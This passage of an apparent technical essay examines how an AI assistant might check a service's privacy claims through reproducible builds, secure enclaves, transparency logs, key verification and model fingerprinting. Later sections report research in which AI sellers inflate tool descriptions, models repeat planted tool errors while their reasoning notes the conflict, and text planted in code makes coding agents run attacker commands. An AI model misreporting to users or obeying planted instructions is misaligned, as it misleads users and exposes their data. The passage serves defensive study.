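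Several rebuilders may get the same result and still all be wrong. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack hidden in "strip", a small utility that removes unneeded information from a program after the compiler has finished. Anyone who rebuilds with the same infected copy of strip gets the same malicious program, bit for bit. An older defence, compiling the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results, doesn't catch this attack because the compiler is clean. Matching rebuilds are therefore much stronger evidence that a program matches its source if the rebuilders obtained their tools from different places.

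### Confer, from the disk to the client

Confer is a private AI chat service run by Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messenger Signal. He says that only users can read their chats and that he can't, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. Confer runs its language model in a TEE, and openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public copy of the files that build its server software, shows how the company connects the running server to public code:

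1. Confer builds a complete disk image. It contains Ubuntu Linux, Nvidia's drivers, a program that runs language models, and supporting software. The build is meant to be fully reproducible.
2. A Linux feature called dm-verity divides the disk into small blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single "root" hash remains.
3. Confer writes the root hash into the settings that the Linux kernel receives when it starts. The TEE includes those settings in its measurement, so changing one byte anywhere on the disk changes the measurement.
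4. Confer signs a list of the expected measurements for the release and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. Before trusting the server, the user's client compares the measurements in the attestation report with the signed list in the log.
6. Anyone else can rebuild the release and check that it gives the listed measurements.

The second and third steps are needed because a measurement of the kernel alone, as in simpler designs, would not change if the operator replaced the chat software on the disk. After the server starts, the kernel also hashes each block every time the server reads it and checks the hash against the tree, so reading a block altered since startup gives an error.

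This design is strong, but the user still has to trust several parties besides the chip's manufacturer. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Private Inference*, a post on Confer's blog, points out that the client must accept only logged releases signed with Confer's key, because an attacker could also add an entry to the log. Whoever controls that key can therefore approve a malicious release, whether that is Confer, a thief or a company acting under a court order. The log doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a record of the release.

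The user also relies on somebody reading the code, because a successful rebuild proves that the server runs the published software but not that the software is safe. An image that includes a whole operating system contains far more code than anyone will read, and much of it may have been compiled by someone other than the rebuilder. For example, mkosi, the tool Confer uses, normally assembles an image from packages that Ubuntu has already compiled. A matching rebuild would then show that Confer used those packages unmodified, but the rebuilder would still be trusting Ubuntu.

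Tinfoil, another service that uses TEEs, has GitHub's servers build its software and publish the measurement in an outside log. Tinfoil openly states that the log proves only which program GitHub built, and that proving the program matches the public source requires rebuilding it.

A service can also do without a log. The company sol pbc makes journal software that can send entries to an AI model in a TEE. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the company compiles the accepted measurements into the open-source app, so it can't change them without visibly giving everyone a new version. It also acknowledges that the company controls all the keys that sign its public records, and that nobody outside the company has rebuilt the server image or audited the design. These admissions make the rest of the description more believable, but an assistant should still treat the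 independent checks as not done.

The same post shows why a matching measurement isn't enough. In November the company released a new server image to fix two security flaws in the old one. It kept the old image in service while users updated, and the app accepted both. An assistant should therefore also check whether a later release fixes a flaw in the image it is about to use.

### How a transparency log works

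A transparency log uses the same kind of hash tree as Confer's disk, with log entries in place of disk blocks. If the log has eight entries, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a tree head.

An inclusion proof lets a client check that a particular entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. In a log of eight entries, the operator proves that entry 3 is included by sending the hash of entry 4, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The client hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in the right order, and checks that it gets the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs 20 hashes and a log with a billion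 needs 30.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries and hasn't changed or deleted any. Suppose the client saved the root when the log had four entries and returns when it has eight. The operator sends the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The client combines it with the old root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. (Other sizes may need a few more hashes.)

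Neither proof shows that a logged release is trustworthy. Someone who steals the translation service's signing key could build a version of the software that copies one user's letters. The user's client won't accept that version until it is in the log, so the thief would add it. Both proofs would then succeed, and the software would copy the letters. The theft would be discovered only if someone, usually called a monitor, read the new entries and investigated a release that nobody had announced. The service is a good monitor because it knows which releases it made. But if the service itself is cheating, the monitor has to be an outsider who rebuilds every release.

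A corrupt log operator can keep two logs and show them to different parties. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes this "split-view" attack on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The operator shows users a log with a malicious certificate and shows monitors a log without it. Each log is internally consistent, so the inclusion and consistency proofs all succeed. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that a corrupt log can hide an entry from an honest monitor, which then has no grounds to blame anyone.

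Users and monitors can discover the second log by comparing tree heads, because the roots will differ. They need to do this over a separate channel, because the server they are checking could alter any messages it carries to make the tree heads appear to match (*Fortress*, 2026). One solution is to have independent witnesses sign each tree head and make clients reject any tree head without those signatures.

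Copies of the same AI assistant read a log for many users, and the developer could use its own network to collect and compare the tree heads they receive. A log operator who showed one user a different history would then be relying on that user's assistant not to report it. Tree heads contain no personal data, so comparing them would reveal very little about users.

### Signal's log of encryption keys

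Logs can hold encryption keys as well as software releases. Logging keys helps against the attack Green considered in the WhatsApp dispute, in which the messenger's server gives Bob an attacker's key instead of Alice's. Users could already detect this attack by comparing codes, but according to *Automatic key verification* (Constantin, 2026), almost nobody did.

Signal introduced an automatic check of users' keys in August 2026. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes a log that records every change to the list of users' keys, and an index for searching it. Bob's app finds Alice's key by repeatedly halving the part of the log left to search, which takes at most 30 steps even with a billion entries. Alice's app follows the same path when it checks her own key, so it reads the entries that Bob's app will rely on.

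Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the security firm Trail of Bits audit the log. For every new entry, they check that nothing earlier has changed and that the new index differs from the old one by only that entry. They sign each version only once, so a server that showed Alice and Bob different logs would lack valid signatures for one of them. Trail of Bits (2026) wrote its auditing program from scratch and receives no payment from Signal, which makes it more independent than most auditors that companies hire for SOC 2.

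The auditors can't tell whether a new key belongs to Alice. An attacker who adds a false key in the proper way will get the auditors' signatures, so Alice's app has to notice any key that isn't hers. Bob's app also has to check again later, because an attacker could add a false key, read some messages and then restore the real one.

Yen writes that these checks together "provide the same assurance as manually verifying safety numbers". This seems slightly generous, because two people who compare codes in person will detect a false key immediately, while the automatic system, as Yen acknowledges, detects it eventually. Because the app accepts auditors' signatures up to seven days old, Trail of Bits calculates that a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for a week. An attacker who wants one set of medical letters needs only a few minutes. Still, very few people compare codes,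 and the risk of leaving permanent evidence in a public log gives attackers a good reason not to try.

An assistant that sends the letters to a user's doctor over Signal should use automatic key verification if it can, though the feature works only when Signal has the doctor's phone number. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* also warns that the feature doesn't verify anyone's real-world identity, so an assistant that sees a green tick could still be sending the letters securely to an impostor.

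### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a way to connect a program to its source when a reproducible build would be too difficult. The developer runs the build once inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report of the build's inputs and outputs, so several people don't have to repeat it.

The TEE starts from a public, open-source image and downloads the source code. A small supervising program records a hash of the source before the build begins. Build scripts can contain malicious code, so the build runs in a sandbox, where it can't alter that record. When the build finishes, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement of the starting image, the hash of the source and the hash of the finished program. The developer publishes this report in a transparency log. Nobody has to produce an identical file again, so differences in dates and file order no longer matter.

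The evaluation covered eleven programs, including five Debian packages that still couldn't be built reproducibly. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds to each build. Excluding that startup time, building all of them took 1 hour 34 minutes instead of 1 hour 22 minutes, an increase of 14%. With a more secure sandbox, the increase was 62%. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build settings, far less work than Debian's twelve-year effort to make its packages reproducible.

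The drawback is that users have to trust the hardware again. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that many known attacks on TEEs don't matter here, because those attacks reveal secrets and a build of public code has none. But the chip's signing key is a secret, and the TEE.fail researchers stole such keys from Intel machines. An attacker with a stolen key could sign a false report that a malicious program came from clean source code. Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking every program built on the affected type of machine and rebuilding it on newer hardware, but this only works after someone discovers the theft.

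Combining the two methods, which the paper also describes, works better. If a program builds reproducibly, its developer can build it inside TEEs from several manufacturers and compare the results. An attacker would then have to break every TEE, and the user needs only one manufacturer to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which one.

Attestable builds also suit companies that keep their code private, as the translation service probably does. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), which builds on this work, the public certificate contains the program's measurement and hashes of the source code and build settings, while the code and the program stay secret. A hash of secret code is useless to the assistant by itself, but if a code auditor has read that version and put the same hash in its report, the assistant could match the report to the certificate, and the certificate's measurement to that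 of the server it is connecting to. It could then confirm that the service runs the version the auditor examined.

An assistant would save time if services stated what outsiders can check. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, propose a signed file for this purpose. The authors work at Google, and the document is an early draft. Each protection gets a level from 1 to 5:

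| Level | What the company makes available |
|---|---|
| 1 | The compiled program |
| 2 | The compiled program, in a form that others can run |
| 3 | The source code |
| 4 | The source code, with a reproducible build |
| 5 | A formal proof of the security properties |

Giving the whole system the level of its weakest part is sensible, but the company assigns the levels and decides which parts to list. A translation service, for example, could leave out the server that turns scans into text. The order of the levels is also debatable. Source code, at level 3, is easier to read than a compiled program, but without a reproducible build nobody can show that the server runs that code. With a compiled program, an outsider can hash it and check that the result matches a measurement.

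### When the operator also supplies the client

The program that runs these checks on the user's side often comes from the company being checked, as Cohere's proxy does. In *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil*, Hugo Landau argues that this makes the encryption incoherent, because users don't need protection from an honest company, and a dishonest one can deliver a client that leaks their data. He applies this argument to every website that advertises end-to-end encryption, and to WhatsApp and Signal, since each company distributes its own app and bans third-party ones.

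The argument is right for ordinary web apps. A website sends its code each time someone opens the page, so the operator could send one user an altered page once and the normal page afterward. The user would probably have no copy of the altered code to show anyone. This matters for Confer, which commenters in the January discussion were using in their browsers. If the page that checks Confer's server comes from Confer, a dishonest Confer could send a user a page that skips the check, without having to defeat remote attestation.

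Code Verify, a browser extension introduced in 2022, can fix part of this. According to Cloudflare, it compares a hash of the code that WhatsApp's website is running in the browser with a hash that Cloudflare holds. A page altered to target one user would fail the comparison. The extension protects only people who install it, and it confirms that they have the published code without showing that the code is safe.

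App stores weaken Landau's argument further. Apple or Google usually delivers the same version of an app to many people, so a cheating company risks being caught, as Green described for WhatsApp. Landau ignores this risk when calling the encryption in WhatsApp and Signal "equally bogus". But most phones install updates automatically, and a company could still put a backdoor in the next one, perhaps on a government's orders. Landau cites Lavabit, an email service Edward Snowden used. The FBI tried to make its owner alter the software to expose Snowden's messages, and the owner shut the service down instead. When the FBI later wanted Apple to weaken an iPhone's protections, Apple argued that the government couldn't force it to, but didn't deny that it was able to do so.

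End-to-end encryption protects stored messages even for people who trust the operator. Landau also claims that it adds nothing for them because TLS already keeps everyone else out, but TLS protects messages only in transit. If the messages had no other protection, a thief who later copied the server's database could read them all, whereas with end-to-end encryption the thief would get only encrypted text. If a less honest owner takes over the service, end-to-end encryption still protects at least the messages sent before the takeover.

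Logged releases are the best answer to Landau's objection. If the client refuses any update that isn't in a public log, the operator can still write a malicious version, but can't give it to one person in secret. The objection still holds if the logging fails, for instance because nobody examines the releases or because the log operator shows different people different versions of the log. It also holds for the first installation, because a client that was malicious from the start won't check any log. Since the log mainly helps people discover an attack afterwards, it deters an operator with a reputation to lose much more than one that plans to disappear.

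An assistant can often avoid the problem by using client software from its own developer. If the translation service publishes a technical interface, the assistant can use this software to check the attestation report, look up the release in the log and encrypt the letters. The service then doesn't control the code that protects the user from it. The user now depends on the assistant's developer for that code, but in most current assistants the developer could read the letters anyway. If the service accepts files only through its own web page, the assistant should assume that the operator could read the letters, even if the published design is good.

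## What the assistant can test for itself

A matching rebuild shows which source code a server runs, but someone still has to read that code, which an assistant can do. The assistant can also use the service with invented data and watch what happens, or check whether the program that responds is the one the service advertises. The operator doesn't pay for any of these checks, but it can prepare for them.

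### Reading the source code

A model reviewing code can miss a real flaw or flag safe code. Suppose a website uses text from a visitor in a database query. If the code inserts that text directly into the query, the visitor can type part of a command and retrieve other people's records. Safe code sends the text separately, so the database never treats it as a command. The two versions look alike, and a model that recognises only the general pattern will flag both.

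*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, presents the Deception Benchmark, released in 2026 to measure both kinds of mistake. It contains 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages. AWS generated samples, tried them on leading models, made them harder, and threw out any that a model got right easily. Of the 9,695 samples that count towards the score, 6,988 come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small fix. In the other 2,707, the code stays the same and its surroundings determine whether it is vulnerable. For example, a network rule may block the attack. Several reviewers independently checked each label, and AWS stopped scoring any sample they couldn't agree on. A human check of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels.

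AWS gave 12 models one attempt at each code sample, about half of which were vulnerable. With a plain request, the models missed at most 5.2% of the real flaws, but they flagged 41.5% to 99.0% of the safe samples. When AWS asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, the false alarm rate fell to between 10.1% and 63.6%, but the models missed 7.0% to 44.2% of the real flaws. No model kept both rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for practical use.

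| Model and request | Safe code flagged | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, plain | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof required | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof required | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, proof required | 10.1% | 33.6% |

With the plain request, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 99.1% of the vulnerable code and 92.5% of the safe code, so its warnings are almost uninformative. Its passes are more useful, because it passed 7.5% of the safe code and only 0.9% of the vulnerable code, a ratio of about eight to one. For GPT-5.4 with proof required, warnings are more useful than passes, because warnings were over six times as common for vulnerable code, while passes were less than three times as common for safe code. An assistant could therefore start with the plain request, clear the code that passes,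 and then require proof for the code that was flagged.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS kept only the samples that models found hard. AWS also didn't test the stronger model GPT-6 Astra or specialised tools that examine code in several steps, though it doubts that extra steps alone would solve the problem. While a tool can confirm that an attack works by carrying it out, no experiment can confirm that code is safe.

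The benchmark also covers accidental flaws, but an assistant handling medical letters mainly needs to check whether the program saves the text to disk, logs it or sends it elsewhere. That is easier to trace in a small program. Xie and colleagues kept their relay small enough for a user's own coding agent to read and rebuild, and the agent then accepts only servers whose measurement matches that build. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious author could still hide something from this review, though it would be harder.

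Models can also be good at comparing code with a description of it. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an early draft that promised to limit how many questions a user could ask. The program did not have this limit yet, and the reviewing model reported that it was missing. An assistant could similarly give a model the rewritten security claim and ask which lines of code would break it.

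### Testing from outside

Many services keep their code private, so the assistant has to learn what it can by using them. It should use a test account and invented letters about a patient with an unusual name, so that any copy is easy to recognise.

The assistant can see where an app sends data by routing the app's connections through a program that decrypts and records them. If the invented name turns up in a message to an advertising company, the claim "we never share your data" is false. Some apps won't connect through such a program, and then the assistant learns only which addresses the app contacts. The recording doesn't show what happens to data after it reaches the operator's server, so it would not have detected OkCupid's data sharing.

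To test deletion, the assistant deletes a letter, waits the hour the service says deletion takes, and tries to get the letter back. It can try the old download link, request the document from another device, export the account's data, and ask customer support to restore the file. If any of these works, the service kept a copy. The letter can also contain a web address that appears nowhere else and leads to a page the assistant's developer controls. A visit three weeks after deletion would be strong evidence that a copy survived, but a visit within minutes would not, because many services automatically scan links for malware.

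The easiest test is to compare the sales page with the privacy policy. If the company promises on its sales page that content is "never stored", but its privacy policy allows it to keep content for 30 days to investigate abuse, at least one is wrong, and the assistant should assume that the company keeps the content. Even if the two documents agree, the company could be lying in both.

These tests can refute a claim, but they can't confirm that a service stores nothing. Two translation services could run the same program, except that one also copies every letter to a disk that outsiders can't access. Both would return the same translations at the same speed and remove deleted letters from the user's account. Every outside test would give the same result for both, so the assistant couldn't tell which one it was using without evidence from inside the server, such as remote attestation or an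 audit. A dishonest operator may also recognise that a new account full of invented patients is a test, and treat it better than a real customer's account.

### Checking which model or tool is answering

The translation service may say that it uses a particular company's model and that this company deletes whatever it receives. That promise does not protect the letters if the service sends them to someone else's model.

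In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities could not be verified ran 15 of the 17, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was written.

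The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to). They used a method called fingerprinting, in which they asked each model chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints didn't match the advertised model. Three more matched, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

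To measure the method's errors, the researchers set up three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% error rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain eleven flagged endpoints. A second method, which tests statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same model, missed about 19% of substitutions.

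Fingerprinting seems less reliable at identifying the replacement model. At two services, the fingerprint of the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet the model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a difficult mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3% on the same competition, so the two services were probably running something much stronger than GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the real model on standard tests, but that is hard to believe when the two models differ so much in ability.

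A match doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% to 37%. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. They also found that higher prices didn't predict better accuracy. A very good imitation could pass both tests. A service can also switch models after passing, so the researchers recommend repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges, which are no more trustworthy than a SOC 2 badge on a website.

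*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes attaching a digital signature that links each answer to the request that produced it. If the model company itself signed its answers, a reseller that secretly used another company's model couldn't supply a valid signature. The signature wouldn't prove which of its own models the company used, and it wouldn't stop the reseller from keeping the letters. The system is still a prototype.

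Tools have a similar identity problem, because assistants often find them in public registries and choose them by description, which an impostor can copy word for word. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies a tool by its behaviour. When somebody first approves a tool, the system records its answers to up to 512 test inputs. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of these inputs, sends them again, and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, it rejects the tool.

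The test inputs need to be secret because an impostor that knew them in advance could pass every time. If an impostor copies the real tool on 90% of inputs, 32 random test inputs will expose it 97% of the time, but that falls to 28% if it copies the tool on 99% of inputs.

In one experiment, eight impostors shared the real tool's description. ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6% of cases, while choosing by description did little better than a random guess. In another experiment, an AI agent worked on 16 tasks with some of its tools replaced by versions that returned wrong values. ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by wrong values from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The usual success score was perfect in every case, so it did not reveal the errors.

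A tool's answers can also change for harmless reasons. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues found that 7 of 59 real tools began giving different answers without a change in version number. They saw no evidence of malice in any of them, and three were weather tools with updated content. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look again before sending data, but it doesn't prove fraud.

Like every other outside test, ProbeID can't detect a tool that answers correctly while sending a copy of the user's messages elsewhere. It also relies on the first recording, so if the tool was already malicious when somebody approved it, ProbeID will keep accepting it.

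### A model that audits secret code

Several researchers propose a way to check code that a company won't publish. A model reads the code inside a TEE and releases only its verdict. The process has four steps:

1. The company loads its source code into a TEE that contains the auditing model.
2. The model answers set questions, such as "Does any part of this program write customers' documents to disk?"
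3. The hardware signs a report that contains the verdict, a hash of the code and the measurement of the auditing software.
4. When the assistant later connects to the service, it checks by remote attestation that the service runs the audited code.

In *πCreds* (2026), the last step is to compare two hashes. But if the audit covered source code, the hashes won't match directly, because the server runs a compiled program. *Attestable Audit* solves this problem by combining the audit with an attestable build of the same source. Its audits can also use conventional testing tools and mathematical proofs.

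Rowstron tested a prototype on the code of 21 published research papers, asking the model whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". With the right paper, all but five were "yes", as expected, and those five looked correct on inspection. Answers to vaguer questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, were less stable, and 18 of 63 changed between the two runs. An assistant should therefore prefer answers to narrow questions.

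The prototype only imitated a TEE. It also sent parts of the code to Google's model over the internet, so the code wasn't yet private from everyone. A small model could run inside the TEE, but it would probably review the code less well. The design limits what the questioner can learn. Each reply is one of four words (true, false, unsure or error) and carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a program.

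The verdict's value depends on how well the model detects problems that the code's author has tried to hide. A dishonest company with access to the same model can keep rewriting its code until the model finds nothing, just as it could reword a privacy page. Suppose each disguised version has a 5% chance of getting past the model. In 50 independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but a determined company could make more than 50. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists resistance to such code as an open research question, and *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes the result as a "soft guarantee".

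Rowstron's design makes the audit harder to rehearse because the company must commit to a hash of every file before the audit starts, without knowing what the outside party will choose to ask. The verdict would be useful evidence for the "never stored" claim, provided the audit also covered the program that turns the scanned letters into text. It would still be weaker evidence than published code, which many people and models can examine, including better models next year.

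### Text aimed at the inspecting model

Most of these checks require a model to read something the operator wrote, which exposes the model to prompt injection. In a July 2026 report, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that text planted in open-source software could make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, even though the user had only asked it to check the software for security problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* names the affected agents as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with several recent models.

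In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived model can do. When a model reads someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person would.

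Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a simple test. Without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in the same session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders.

An assistant can set stricter limits when it inspects code than when it tests a live service, because reading code requires only the untrusted text. It should read the code in a separate session that has no user data or passwords and can't run commands or send messages. Testing a live service requires a connection, so the test session should contain only invented letters and be able to contact only that service.

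The session that holds the real letters shouldn't read a free-form report from the inspector either, because the report could contain planted instructions. Rowstron's system uses an ordinary filter that blocks everything except the four permitted answers, and an assistant could use the same kind of filter.

These precautions protect the user's data, but a planted comment can still cause the inspecting model to answer "safe". The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should base security-critical decisions on an agent that reads untrusted material. Its advice isn't limited to national security or critical infrastructure, so it applies here too. But without an inspection, someone with letters to translate would often have to rely on the sales page, so an isolated inspection still seems worth doing if the assistant treats a pass as only modest evidence.

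Warnings are less open to this kind of manipulation, because an operator has no reason to plant text that makes its own service look worse. If the inspector finds hidden instructions addressed to AI reviewers, the assistant should withhold the letters. An outside contributor might have added the instructions without the company's knowledge, but even then, the company published code without checking it.

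## How AI agents respond to claims they have not checked

An assistant won't run these checks if it simply accepts what it reads, as experiments suggest many current agents do. None of the experiments below used a forged certificate, a fake trust badge or a false claim of encryption. The closest one used false statements about whether a piece of software still had active developers. Three others measured how agents handle private data. The rest used material such as general knowledge, arithmetic, scams and product features, so their numbers apply to a claim like "never stored" only by analogy.

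### Wrong results from tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put errors into the output of an agent's tools and recorded whether those errors reached the user. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did calculations. For the web search, they used 418 factual questions and replaced the right answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. For example, a search for the German chancellor returned Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

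On average, the models repeated the planted answer in 68.0% of the runs in which it appeared in their search results. They repeated 40.1% of the false claims in summaries and 35.5% of the wrong calculations. Even when the planted answer had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

These figures alone don't prove that models trust their tools too much, because a model that doesn't know an answer has to rely on its search results. The researchers therefore also asked the questions without tools. When a model could answer correctly by itself, it still switched to the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading the altered results.

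Many of the 14 models were small. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of the search questions. These four models repeated about half of the planted answers and abandoned 33.3% to 40.0% of the answers they had got right without a tool. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 already have successors, which may do better.

The models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict, but their answers rarely included a warning. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and it usually contained the correct value as well. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated the planted answer in a search run, 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the answers in those runs warned the user. Across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the answers that contained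 a planted error came with a warning, and the rate was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, the model that gave most of the warnings.

An assistant could fail in the same way with the medical letters. It might write in its reasoning that a translation service can't be end-to-end encrypted in the usual sense, then upload the letters and tell the user that the service is secure. A developer who read only the final message wouldn't find out that the model's reasoning had mentioned the problem.

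The researchers tried three additions to the prompt on six of the models:

| Instruction added | Wrong search answers repeated | False summary claims repeated | Wrong calculations repeated | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
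| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Telling the models to check conflicting results was the best compromise, because it reduced errors without making them doubt correct results. But they still repeated 70% of the wrong search answers. Searching again had limited value because the researchers had chosen one wrong answer for each question and planted it in the results. An assistant that checks a privacy claim by reading more of the vendor's website has the same problem, because the vendor chooses what appears there.

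Labels helped even less. The researchers marked search results as having high or low reliability and told the models to take this into account. With the "low" label, the models repeated 70.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 74.9% with the "high" label. Naming the source made almost no difference, with 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for the social network X. A note that says "the vendor wrote this" will probably not make a model much more careful either. (Retraining the models gave only limited gains.)

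For calculations, the six models repeated 40.2% of the wrong results when they came from the calculation program, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. The source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the model's access to tools. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about verification software that a vendor supplies. If such a program returns "attestation valid", an assistant may accept it more readily than it would accept the same words on the vendor's sales page.

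It is hard to say whether models would believe security claims more or less readily. They repeated wrong answers more often on fast-changing facts, and false claims more often on papers published after their training, presumably because they knew less about them. An assistant will usually know nothing about how a small translation company deletes files, which suggests it would repeat false claims about this more often. But search results normally deserve more trust than advertising, so a model may be more skeptical of a sales page than it was of these results.

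### Descriptions that sellers write for agents

An agent that needs a tool often picks one from a list, using descriptions that the suppliers wrote. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an appealing description can be enough to make an agent choose a malicious tool, without any hidden instruction. The attack succeeded 81% to 95% of the time across four models and ten simulated kinds of work. The agents also held an invented user's personal details and had been told not to disclose them, but the malicious tools still obtained a significant amount of this data. The experiment didn't set out to test false privacy claims. The models it used, which included Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

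Newer models still respond to promotional language. Haochuan Kevin Wang (2026), cited in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), found that it can multiply a tool's use even when a rival tool does exactly the same thing, and that warning the agent had little effect.

Tang and colleagues built a market with AI agents as buyers and sellers. They took ten real tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on 360 questions per platform, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none.

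Each tool had an AI seller, which knew what its tool returned and could see every tool's description and how often buyers had chosen it. The seller's instructions gave it only one objective, to get more selections in the next round, and let it rewrite or keep its description. They didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer read ten descriptions of up to 300 characters each and chose one tool.

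Buyers using the human vendors' descriptions chose a tool that could answer 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions. Unverified descriptions can therefore be useful while most sellers are honest. The AI sellers then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. Sellers on all five models tested claimed that their tools returned more and more kinds of data, including some that the tools usually failed to return.

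On four of the models, the exaggeration stayed small. The average Amazon description went from 0.4 claims that the tool usually failed to meet to between 0.9 and 1.6, and buyers did about as well as before. But on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the number rose to 5.6, and sellers copied the wording of whichever tools were winning. In one round, the descriptions of six tools opened with the same sentence as the product tool their sellers had copied.

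At that point the descriptions no longer gave the buyers any useful information. The buyers' success on Amazon fell to about 30%, compared with 28% for a random choice. They chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the list for every question. One of the ten tools was a database of seller contacts that couldn't answer any of the questions. Buyers chose it only in the rounds when its own description presented it as a tool for product data.

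Exaggeration could also hurt the seller of the most capable tool even when buyers still did well. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, that tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's, although both assistants read the same descriptions. Most of Codex's choices went to other tools that could also answer many of the questions.

The buyers had no way to test a tool or read about it elsewhere, so these results don't prove that they were gullible. When ten descriptions look the same, the first is as good a choice as any. Security claims could create the same problem if every translation service advertises "end-to-end encrypted, SOC 2 certified, run in secure enclaves, never stored", because an assistant couldn't use those words to choose between them.

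In a shorter run, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when a sentence added to their instructions asked them to claim only what their tools returned. But the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should show its own records of each tool's output next to the description. That would work for Amazon data, because the marketplace can see the output, but the records wouldn't show whether a translation service has kept a copy of somebody's letters.

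### A false claim with a valid signature

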